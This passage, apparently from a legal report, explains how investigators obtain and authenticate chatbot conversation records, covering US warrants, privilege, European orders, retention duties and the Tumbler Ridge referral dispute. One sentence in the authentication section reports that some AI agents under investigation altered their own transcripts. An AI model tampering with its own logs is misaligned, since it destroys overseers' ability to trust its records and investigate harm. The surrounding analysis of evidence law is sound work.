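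The warrant came from a child-exploitation inquiry. Since 2019, Homeland Security Investigations had been trying to identify who ran at least 15 dark-web CSAM forums with at least 300,000 users, according to heise's *Precedent*. The suspected administrator told an undercover agent in a chat that he used ChatGPT, and he copied some of his prompts and the answers into the conversation. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Another produced verses in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A." Neither prompt concerned abuse, but hardly anyone else could have received the same answers.

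The warrant required OpenAI to find the account and hand over the user's other conversations, the names and addresses linked to the account, and its payment data. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, but the investigators did not need it. The suspect had told the agent that he was having medical examinations, had lived in Germany for seven years and had a father who served in Afghanistan. These details led them to a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein Air Force Base, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to promote and distribute abuse material. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner* and quotes Diggs, a former U.S. Attorney, who expects "a lot more warrants" like it.

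### What the company may hold

In that case the investigators wanted to know who the user was. An investigator who wants to know why a chatbot sent a message, or whether anyone at the company knew, needs other records, many of which never reach the user's phone.

| Record | What it can show | Can a phone or screenshot supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and their times | What each side wrote, and in what order | Usually, unless the user deleted them |
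| Account and payment data | Who the user was, the age they gave, where they logged in | Only in part |
| Model version | Which model wrote the reply | Sometimes a name, seldom the exact version |
| System prompt | What the deployer had told the model to do | No |
| Memory | What the model could draw on from earlier chats | Saved notes, but not what it used for a given reply |
| Safety-filter decisions | What the software flagged or blocked | No, apart from warnings shown to the user |
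| Staff review notes | Whether an employee saw the conversation | No |
| Agent action records | Commands run, websites opened, files changed | Only what the app displays |

Messages and account data are often enough for a case against the user. In a case against the company, staff review notes matter most, because an automatic flag, like those on Adam Raine's messages, does not show that anybody read it.

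Not every company keeps all of these records for every chat. A deployer may store its system prompt only once, for instance, so investigators have to work out from the prompt's change history which version applied on a particular night. If the deployer rents its model from a separate developer, that developer may have its own copy of the requests and its own filter results, and the police then have to send a demand to each company.

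### Consent

The quickest way to get a record of a conversation is to ask the person who had it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave police his passcode and agreed to a search of his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. A victim, or the parent of a young victim, can also consent, as R's mother did in effect when she brought the chats to the police. A user can also download their ChatGPT history, which is better evidence than screenshots because it is complete and timestamped.

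In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent to the release of his Yahoo emails. But federal law allows a company to release messages with consent and does not require it to, so parents in Megan Garcia's position may still have to fight the company for its copy.

### Subpoena, court order and warrant

The main American law on records held by online services is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. With a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval, prosecutors can obtain basic details such as the user's name, login times, internet addresses and means of payment. For other records about the account they need a court order, and must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant. For the messages themselves they need a search warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. (The Act's wording allows less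 for some messages, but since a federal appeals court ruled on emails in 2010, large companies have generally insisted on a warrant.)

OpenAI (2026) follows this scheme in its policy for government requests, which took effect on 1 January. It requires a warrant or equivalent for content, and a subpoena, court order or warrant for everything else. It can release data without any of these when somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. It notifies the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids the notice, so investigators who want to keep an inquiry secret need a court order prohibiting it.

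Under the policy, OpenAI will also preserve a user's data for 90 days on request, and for another 90 if asked again, but it might not otherwise keep the records. A preservation request does not need a judge's approval, so an officer who finds a worrying chat on a phone can send one the same day and apply for the warrant afterwards.

The Act mainly protects users, and much of the evidence against a company has little to do with any one account. Policies, test results and emails between managers are ordinary business documents that prosecutors can subpoena, as Florida's did. A flag attached to a user's account is probably a record about that user, so a court order or warrant is safer than a subpoena. An investigator who asks only for "the chat log" is unlikely to receive the flags or the emails.

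### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act for services that let people send and receive communications, and for those that store or process data for the public. ChatGPT is an awkward fit for the first category because its users aren't communicating with another person. It may not fit the second either. According to the text reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, the Act protects stored content only if a company holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and is not authorised to access it for other purposes. A company that trains its models on its users' chats appears to be using them for another purpose.

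In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) nevertheless argues that the Act applies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what passes between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search terms and web form entries as content. The surveillance law specialists Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado reach a similar conclusion from the Act's legislative history. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers agreed that many chatbots probably fit both categories.

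Government practice supports this view to some extent. The agent who applied for the ChatGPT warrant cited the Act's provisions for both kinds of service without saying which kind OpenAI was, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, in what a Stanford lecture describes as a stalking case involving harassing messages and swatting (hoax emergency calls that send armed police to a victim's home). Under its policy, which is looser than OpenAI's, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

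If a court held that the Act did not cover chatbots, users could still invoke the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The government has long argued, citing Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s on bank and telephone records, that people lose this protection for information they give to a company. The Court took a different view of phone location data in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. According to an article in Best Lawyers, the case establishes that people do not waive their rights by giving a company data in order to use its service, and this reasoning suits chat logs, although the decision does not cover them. Until an appeals court settles the matter, investigators should get a warrant for chats regardless of the company's policy, because a court might later exclude evidence obtained with only a subpoena.

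If the Act does apply, it restricts private parties as well as the government. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that it probably bars civil subpoenas to companies like OpenAI for the content of a subscriber's chats, so a litigant has to get them from the user. For the same reason, a criminal defendant who believes his accuser rehearsed a false story with ChatGPT could not simply subpoena the conversation from OpenAI. Pell and Salgado propose amending the Act to address cases where defendants need this kind of evidence.

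### How often police ask

Police requests are still few but rising quickly. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, 13 of them for content. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many: 146 for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergencies.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported far fewer requests for the second half of 2025, its latest published period. It received two requests for content and supplied data for both. It also received 20 requests for other data, supplying data for seven, and seven preservation requests. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, so police receive reports from the company much more often than they ask it for records.

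### Searching everyone's conversations

The ChatGPT warrant worried privacy lawyers because it gave the text of a conversation and sought the user's identity, whereas an ordinary warrant names an account. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, accepts that this warrant was narrow, since only one account was likely to have had those exact exchanges. The concern is that the next one might be what she calls a "reverse prompt warrant", which would seek the identity of everybody who typed a certain question.

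Google's experience suggests that such demands would multiply. After the company began to comply with warrants for every phone in a certain area, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. It eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. The law professor Paul Ohm argues in a Lawfare paper that the Act probably does not authorise reverse searches at all. He wants Congress to ban them by default and allow specific kinds under strict conditions, starting with location searches.

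His default seems right for most prompts. A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot how long a body takes to decompose would expose the private conversations of crime novelists, students and the recently bereaved to the police. A warrant for a long, unusual answer that a suspect has copied to an undercover agent does not carry this risk, and a ban without an exception for such cases would have stopped the Maine warrant.

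Companies can also limit what they are able to hand over. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt chats so that even its own staff could not read them. That would protect innocent users from broad searches, but police would have to rely more on searching phones or getting users' consent. It would also protect OpenAI, by making it harder to find out what its product had told people.

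### Heppner and legal privilege

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena in 2025, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege over the documents because he had written them in order to talk to his lawyers and had later shared them with his lawyers.

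In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the defendant's claim that attorney-client privilege protected his chats with Claude, and described the question as new nationwide. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to decide the issue. The judge also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government authorities. Nor had Heppner consulted Claude on his lawyers' instructions. If he had, the judge wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, like an accountant whom a lawyer hires to explain a client's books.

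Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case. The argument failed because his lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reveal their strategy. In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan used the doctrine to protect the ChatGPT material of a woman who was representing herself in a civil case. The two decisions are fairly easy to reconcile, since someone without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's preparation herself.

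*Heppner* is weakest on confidentiality. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages in response to legal demands, and nobody thinks this ends the privilege for a client who emails his lawyer. Training on users' messages is a better way to distinguish chatbots from email, but some users can turn it off. The rest of the ruling is solid, and it would also apply to people who use a chatbot as a therapist. The psychotherapist privilege that the Supreme Court recognised in 1996 covers licensed professionals. Sam Altman has called for similar protection for conversations with AI. For now, an investigator with a proper warrant can read a suspect's confession to a chatbot.

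### Records held in Europe, and British powers

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Under its January policy, police from outside Ireland must go through their governments, for example by mutual legal assistance. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, provides a faster route. An authority in one member state can send a production order directly to a company's establishment or representative in another, and the company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

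A prosecutor can order basic subscriber data for any offence. An order for content needs a judge's approval, and the offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, though the regulation exempts some offences from this threshold, including child sexual abuse and certain computer crimes. The authorities in the company's state must usually be notified of an order for content and can refuse it on limited grounds. An investigator can also order a company to preserve data until a production order arrives.

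Besides communications services, the regulation covers online services that store or process data for their users, if storage is a "defining component" of the service. ChatGPT probably qualifies because it keeps users' conversations and files, but a chatbot on a shop's website probably does not if it keeps nothing after the customer closes the window. The orders also do not cover managers' emails or test results. To get those, a European prosecutor still needs the kind of American help that France was refused.

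British users get ChatGPT from OpenAI's American company, so the EU rules do not help British police. Under an agreement with the United States that came into force in 2022, a British judge can make an order that goes straight to an American company. The agreement covers businesses that let the public communicate or store or process data, so it applies to chatbots more clearly than the American Act does. But it is limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The section 15A offence of sexual communication with a child has a maximum of two, so police investigating that offence alone would have to use mutual legal assistance. Encouraging suicide has a maximum of 14 years, so it qualifies.

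Police can use the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 to ask a judge for a production order against a company in Britain. They can also copy the contents of a phone if its user hands it over voluntarily and agrees to the search. A parent can agree for a young child.

### Showing that the log is genuine

In an American federal court, whoever offers a chat log must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. This is a low standard. An officer can testify that he copied the chat from the suspect's phone, and details that only the suspect would know can help connect the suspect to the chat. For the company's copy, a qualified employee can sign a certificate that the system produces accurate records, so there is usually no need to call a witness.

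Screenshots are the easiest chat records to fake, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser and capture the result. The best check is to compare the screenshot with the company's log. Courts have seen few disputes over AI fakes so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with one.

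The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence is keeping a rule on AI fakes in reserve. The draft, printed in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would require a party who alleges that an item is an AI fake to first produce evidence of that. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. The draft covers only fakes made with generative AI, so a screenshot altered by hand would remain under the ordinary low standard.

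An agent under investigation may have changed its own records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their transcripts. A certificate that the logging system normally works does not rule this out, so investigators need a second record that the agent could not reach, such as the logs of the website it visited. Hugging Face's own logs served that purpose in July.

### Why the chatbot's words are not usually hearsay

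Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as coming from "a person", so American courts have held that machine output is not hearsay. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted a Google Earth image on which the program had marked the coordinates of an arrest, since no human had made the claim about the location. Furman's report takes a similar view of AI, because a machine cannot be cross-examined anyway. English law also defines hearsay as a statement made by a person, but if a machine's output depends on information that somebody typed in, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate.

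In most of the cases described so far, the hearsay question would not arise. A prosecutor who showed a jury the message telling Zane Shamblin to "rest easy" would be trying to prove that ChatGPT sent it, not that anything in it was true. A user's own messages are admissible against that user as statements by a party to the case.

The difficulty arises when someone wants the jury to believe what the system said. Suppose detectives ask a chatbot why it encouraged a child to run away, and it answers that its developer trained it to keep users talking. The answer is not hearsay, but it is almost worthless as evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

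### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 would partly address this problem. If a party offers AI output without calling an expert, and the output would count as expert opinion if it came from a human, it would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The rule would cover, for example, a program's classification of a photograph as synthetic, but not normally a chat log that a prosecutor offers only to prove what the chatbot wrote.

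The committee published the rule for comment in August 2025. Some commentators said there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said AI evidence was already appearing in criminal cases without an expert. In May 2026 the committee revised the text to ordinarily require an expert, but decided not to send it forward. Even if revived, the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee planned an October symposium on whether this rule and the deepfake rule were needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

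Under current rules, a certificate can establish that output is authentic without establishing that it is reliable, as Furman's report points out. An investigator who uses AI to sort thousands of log entries, as Hugging Face did, should therefore have a human expert check the result and testify to it.

### The English presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. From 1984 prosecutors had to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 because it had become a burden in routine cases. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers using data from Horizon, an accounting system that showed money missing when it was not. The defendants seldom had the records that would have exposed the faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for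 views on changing the presumption, and suggested leaving it in place for material that a device merely records, such as text messages.

A chat log is partly that kind of material. The user's half records what someone typed, while software generated the chatbot's half. The presumption helps to prove that the log recorded both halves accurately, but not that the chatbot's statements are true. The presumption is fairly harmless when prosecutors use a company's log against the company, which can check its own system. A user who disputes the log is in a similar position to the branch managers, and should be able to see how the company recorded, stored and exported it.

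### Why the system may not say it again

If detectives test a suspicious chat by typing the same question into the same app, a different answer proves almost nothing. A model's replies vary by chance and with the earlier conversation, and the company may since have changed the model or its filters. Replies can differ even with the element of chance switched off. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same request 1,000 times under that setting and got 80 different answers. The differences came from tiny rounding effects that depend on how many other requests the computers are handling.

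A better test restores the conversation as it stood just before the disputed reply, with the same model and system prompt, and generates that one reply many times. This usually requires the company's cooperation. The test measures how often the model produces a similar reply, which is relevant to what the company could have discovered by testing. Investigators don't need it to prove what the chatbot wrote to the victim, because the log already shows that.

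If attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of producing a harmful reply, the chance of seeing that reply at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the reply appears in 0.3 per cent of attempts, an investigator has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it in 10 attempts and about a 26 per cent chance in 100. A 95 per cent chance requires 998 attempts.

By the same formula, if 1,000 attempts produce no harmful reply, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, because at any higher rate this would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The rate could still be 0.01 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce no harmful reply about nine times in ten, but a million similar conversations would produce about 100. So a company cannot show that a screenshot is fake by failing to reproduce the reply, even in 1,000 attempts.

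Both sides can use these numbers. A manager whose staff tried a dangerous conversation 50 times and saw nothing wrong can honestly say the tests were clean, even though 50 tries had only a 14 per cent chance of catching a reply that appears 0.3 per cent of the time. Prosecutors could answer that running the conversation 1,000 times would have cost very little. That argument would support a charge of negligence better than one of recklessness. If the staff had seen the reply even once and released the model anyway, the case for recklessness would be much stronger.

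This testing requires the original model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine's parents blame for his death, from ChatGPT in February 2026, less than a year after he died. Tests on its successors cannot show how often GPT-4o would have sent the same messages, and a newer model may pass only because the company fixed the problem. If the company still has the old model's files, a court could order it to run an agreed test while an independent expert watches. If it has deleted them, investigators have only the log, other users' logs and whatever tests the company ran at the time.

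A preservation request should name the model version, the system prompt and the filter settings as well as the user's account. In its policy, OpenAI promises to preserve only "user data", which probably does not include the model. Police who expect to need the model should seek a court order covering it before the company retires it.

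## What companies must keep and report

A preservation request can save only what the company has not yet deleted. When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days, so a detective who hears about the chat two months later may be too late. For part of 2025, a court stopped OpenAI from deleting these conversations because of a civil lawsuit. The New York Times and other news publishers had sued the company for copying their articles, and they wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copied passages.

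### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting possible evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence in the case, refused at first to make the company keep everything. She asked its lawyers whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. They answered that users had chosen to delete those chats and that privacy laws around the world protected that choice. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would set the chats aside without an order, so she issued one. *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to keep and separate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

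The order applied to ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, and to most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not apply to the versions for large organisations and universities, or to business customers with "zero data retention" contracts, whose requests and answers OpenAI never stores. OpenAI promised in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that only a small legal and security team could access the data it stored separately.

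OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified such a broad requirement. Wang had already refused to reconsider, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June, according to MediaPost.

OpenAI had a good point about proportion, since people had deleted these chats believing they would disappear, and very few of the chats can have involved a newspaper article. The publishers' best answer is that the deleted chats may differ from the rest, because someone who used ChatGPT to read a paid article for free has a reason to delete the chat. That argument is much stronger in a criminal case. Someone who asked a chatbot how to get rid of a body has a strong reason to delete the chat, and a child may delete one out of shame.

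The parties agreed to end the order, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume deleting logs from 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep future logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had listed. An order aimed at particular accounts, like this last requirement, would have been easier to defend at the start.

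European law probably explains the exception for European users. People there have a right to have their data erased unless, for instance, European or national law requires the company to keep it, and an American judge's order is not such a law. The right also doesn't cover data that somebody needs for a legal claim, but that limit could hardly have justified keeping every European's deleted chats.

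OpenAI says it still holds "limited historical" data from April to September 2025. (The order dates from May, but chats that users had deleted in mid-April were probably still awaiting removal.) Police investigating an incident outside Europe that summer should therefore ask for this data, even if the suspect deleted the conversation. OpenAI says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant is one, though the company might argue that the data was not kept for use in unrelated cases.

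### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the claims, and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Judge Stein rejected that in January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. According to the National Law Review, the court was satisfied on privacy because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing order restricted what the publishers could do with the material. In March 2026 Wang added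 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

An anonymous sample of conversations can show how often a model behaved in a particular way with real users, which is hard to establish by testing, though it cannot identify a suspect. If ChatGPT gave a certain kind of dangerous reply in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 examples. Prosecutors who want to know what a company could have discovered about its own product might ask for a similar sample, which would expose far less about each user than a search of named accounts.

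The publishers' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), filed in July, alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, kept deleting after the May 2025 order, and told the court for two years that it could not search its data when it could. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Nobody has reported a ruling. Whoever is right, an investigator who hears that a company cannot search its logs should ask an engineer as well as the lawyers, under oath if possible.

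### What the law requires companies to keep

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general rule that a chatbot company must store conversations for a set period. Most duties to keep them begin only when somebody makes a request, a report or a claim.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must keep | For how long | Does it reach a consumer chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preservation request, 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f) | Communications services and services that store or process data for the public | Records and other evidence they hold, once a government body asks | 90 days, and 90 more on a renewed request | Probably |
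| US child-abuse reports, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A | The same kinds of service | The reported material, and accessible files that give context | One year from the report | Probably, and AI companies already report |
| US obstruction law, 18 U.S.C. §§ 1512 and 1519 | Everybody | Anything whose destruction would be meant to hinder an official proceeding or federal investigation | No fixed period | Yes |
| US civil procedure, Rule 37(e) | Anyone in a federal lawsuit or who should expect one | Relevant electronic records | Until the case is over | Yes |
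| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months | Usually not |
| UK notices after a child's death, Online Safety Act | Services that receive a notice from Ofcom | Information about the child's use of the service | One year, which Ofcom can extend | Only if the Act covers the chatbot |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Full versions of safety documents they published with parts removed | Five years | It covers the developer's documents, not chats |

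The preservation statute covers "records and other evidence", which is broader than the "user data" that OpenAI promises to preserve. Police could argue that the statute's wording includes safety flags, reviewers' notes and perhaps the system prompt. The statute does not require a company to record anything new, so it does not help police obtain a chat that the company never stored. It also applies only if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, which is unsettled. If a court held that the Act did not cover them, police would have only the company's voluntary promise until they obtained a warrant or other order.

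Until 2024, companies had to keep the contents of a CyberTipline report for only 90 days. Congress extended the period to a year, partly because the evidence was often gone by the time police got to a report. Companies must also keep files that give context, which matters particularly for AI images because these files should include the user's prompt and the photograph he uploaded. In the Wyoming case, xAI allegedly sent NCMEC only the innocent original photograph. If so, it still had a duty to keep the generated images, provided it could reasonably access them.

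Obstruction depends on intent. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, whose staff had shredded papers about their client Enron, because the trial judge had not told the jury it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court also said that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid policy on discarding documents. Automatic deletion after 30 days is such a policy. If a company leaves it running after a user's death because nobody thought about it, the company has not committed obstruction. A manager who knows the police are coming and leaves it running to get rid of the chats risks up to 20 years in prison.

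The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that requires companies to create logs, but the requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and policing, which do not normally include companion chatbots. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

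Bereaved parents pushed for Britain's rule, among them Ellen Roome, who could not get the records of what her 14-year-old son Jools had been looking at online before he died in 2022. Under a 2025 amendment, a coroner investigating a child's death can notify Ofcom, which must then order online services to keep what they hold about the child. Megan Garcia, by contrast, had to sue. The rule applies only after a death, so it would not have helped the mother of the 13-year-old whom a Character.AI chatbot allegedly groomed.

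### Tumbler Ridge

Most of these rules concern what a company keeps after something has gone wrong, but the dispute in Canada is over what OpenAI should have told the police beforehand.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. Police say about 25 other people were hurt. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the suspect, Jesse Van Rootselaar, eight months earlier (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Conversations on that account described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic.

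O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the account to the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After software detected the account, human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) confirms that staff considered a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm suing OpenAI on behalf of the Raines, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. It also quotes OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers turned up unannounced.

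In most of the cases so far, a company could say that only its software had seen the messages. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI had read them, so it is much easier to prove what the staff knew. The conduct element is harder to prove, because any wrong they did was a failure to act. Canadian law treats a failure to act as criminal negligence only if there was already a legal duty to act, and no statute required OpenAI to pass on what its reviewers had read. That helps explain why British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The province also sued OpenAI in California over the failure to warn, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

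OpenAI changed its practice. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that reviewers can refer a user to police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. Sam Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

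In her letter, written sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary said some of these changes had been made "several months" earlier. If the looser criteria were in use by the end of 2025, reviewing the accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time. There is no sign that OpenAI did such a review. A company that lowers its referral threshold should review the cases that fell just short of the old one.

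More recent press reports suggest that ChatGPT coached the shooter. If so, Canadian prosecutors will face the same questions as Florida's. After those reports, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant a new law or a bill the government had already introduced (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

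That bill, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), dates from 10 June. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, it would require chatbot and social media companies to describe how they decide when to alert the police and how often they do so. It would not require them to alert anyone, an omission that Sharma regretted in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The bill would also make social media companies keep content that incites violence for a year after removing it, and then destroy it unless a court order or police demand requires them to keep it. This duty would not cover private chats with a chatbot, because it excludes content that was never accessible on the service.

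### Should companies have to warn the police?

Doctors and lawyers have faced the same problem for longer. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In a 1999 case about a psychiatrist's report on a violent offender from British Columbia, Canada's Supreme Court let the psychiatrist break confidentiality if the danger to an identifiable person or group was clear, serious and imminent, but did not say that he had to.

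OpenAI's old threshold was close to the Canadian test. That test works for a psychiatrist who has spent hours with one patient and can ask more questions, but a reviewer at OpenAI sees a few pages from a stranger, who may be writing fiction.

The main practical objection is false alarms, because chatbots have so many users. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would produce about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. If human reviewers then threw out 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 80 per cent of the real ones, the police would receive 1,072 names, 72 of them real. These figures are invented, but in this example whether the reports are useful depends mostly on the human review. If about one name in fifteen were real, a careful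 conversation at the door would be worthwhile, but sending armed officers would be dangerous for the other fourteen people.

A warning to police may also fail to prevent harm. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody knows what Canadian officers would have done with Van Rootselaar's name in June 2025. But police may know things a company does not, such as previous calls to the same address or a gun in the house, and they can consider the chat alongside that information.

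The other objection is surveillance. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, notes that earlier versions of Canada's online harms bill dealt mainly with social media, whereas chatbots hold much more intimate material. Michael Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) opposes using that law for chatbots. An Epoch Times opinion article, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that vague duties, backed by penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, will push companies to monitor more conversations and to report people whenever they are unsure. The bill does create that incentive, even though it contains no duty to report. If people expect to be reported, someone who wants to stop having violent thoughts may decide not to tell anyone, including a chatbot that might have persuaded him to get help.

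The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* stresses that OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge conversations several times. The company was already monitoring them, so in this case users had lost their privacy with little benefit to the public.

The best compromise seems to be a narrow duty for companies to tell the police once an employee has read a conversation and concluded that somebody is in real danger of being killed or badly hurt. Like the American rule on CSAM, it would not require companies to search. It therefore has the weakness Arlen identified in corporate criminal law, that a company can avoid the duty by not looking. It would also have made no difference at Tumbler Ridge unless the law set the threshold for reporting, because OpenAI's reviewers had looked and concluded that the danger was not imminent. The law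 would have to drop the requirement of an imminent attack, as OpenAI now says it has done, and accept more false alarms.

### Reporting incidents to regulators

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents, though the reports go to a regulator, usually after the incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained models using the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

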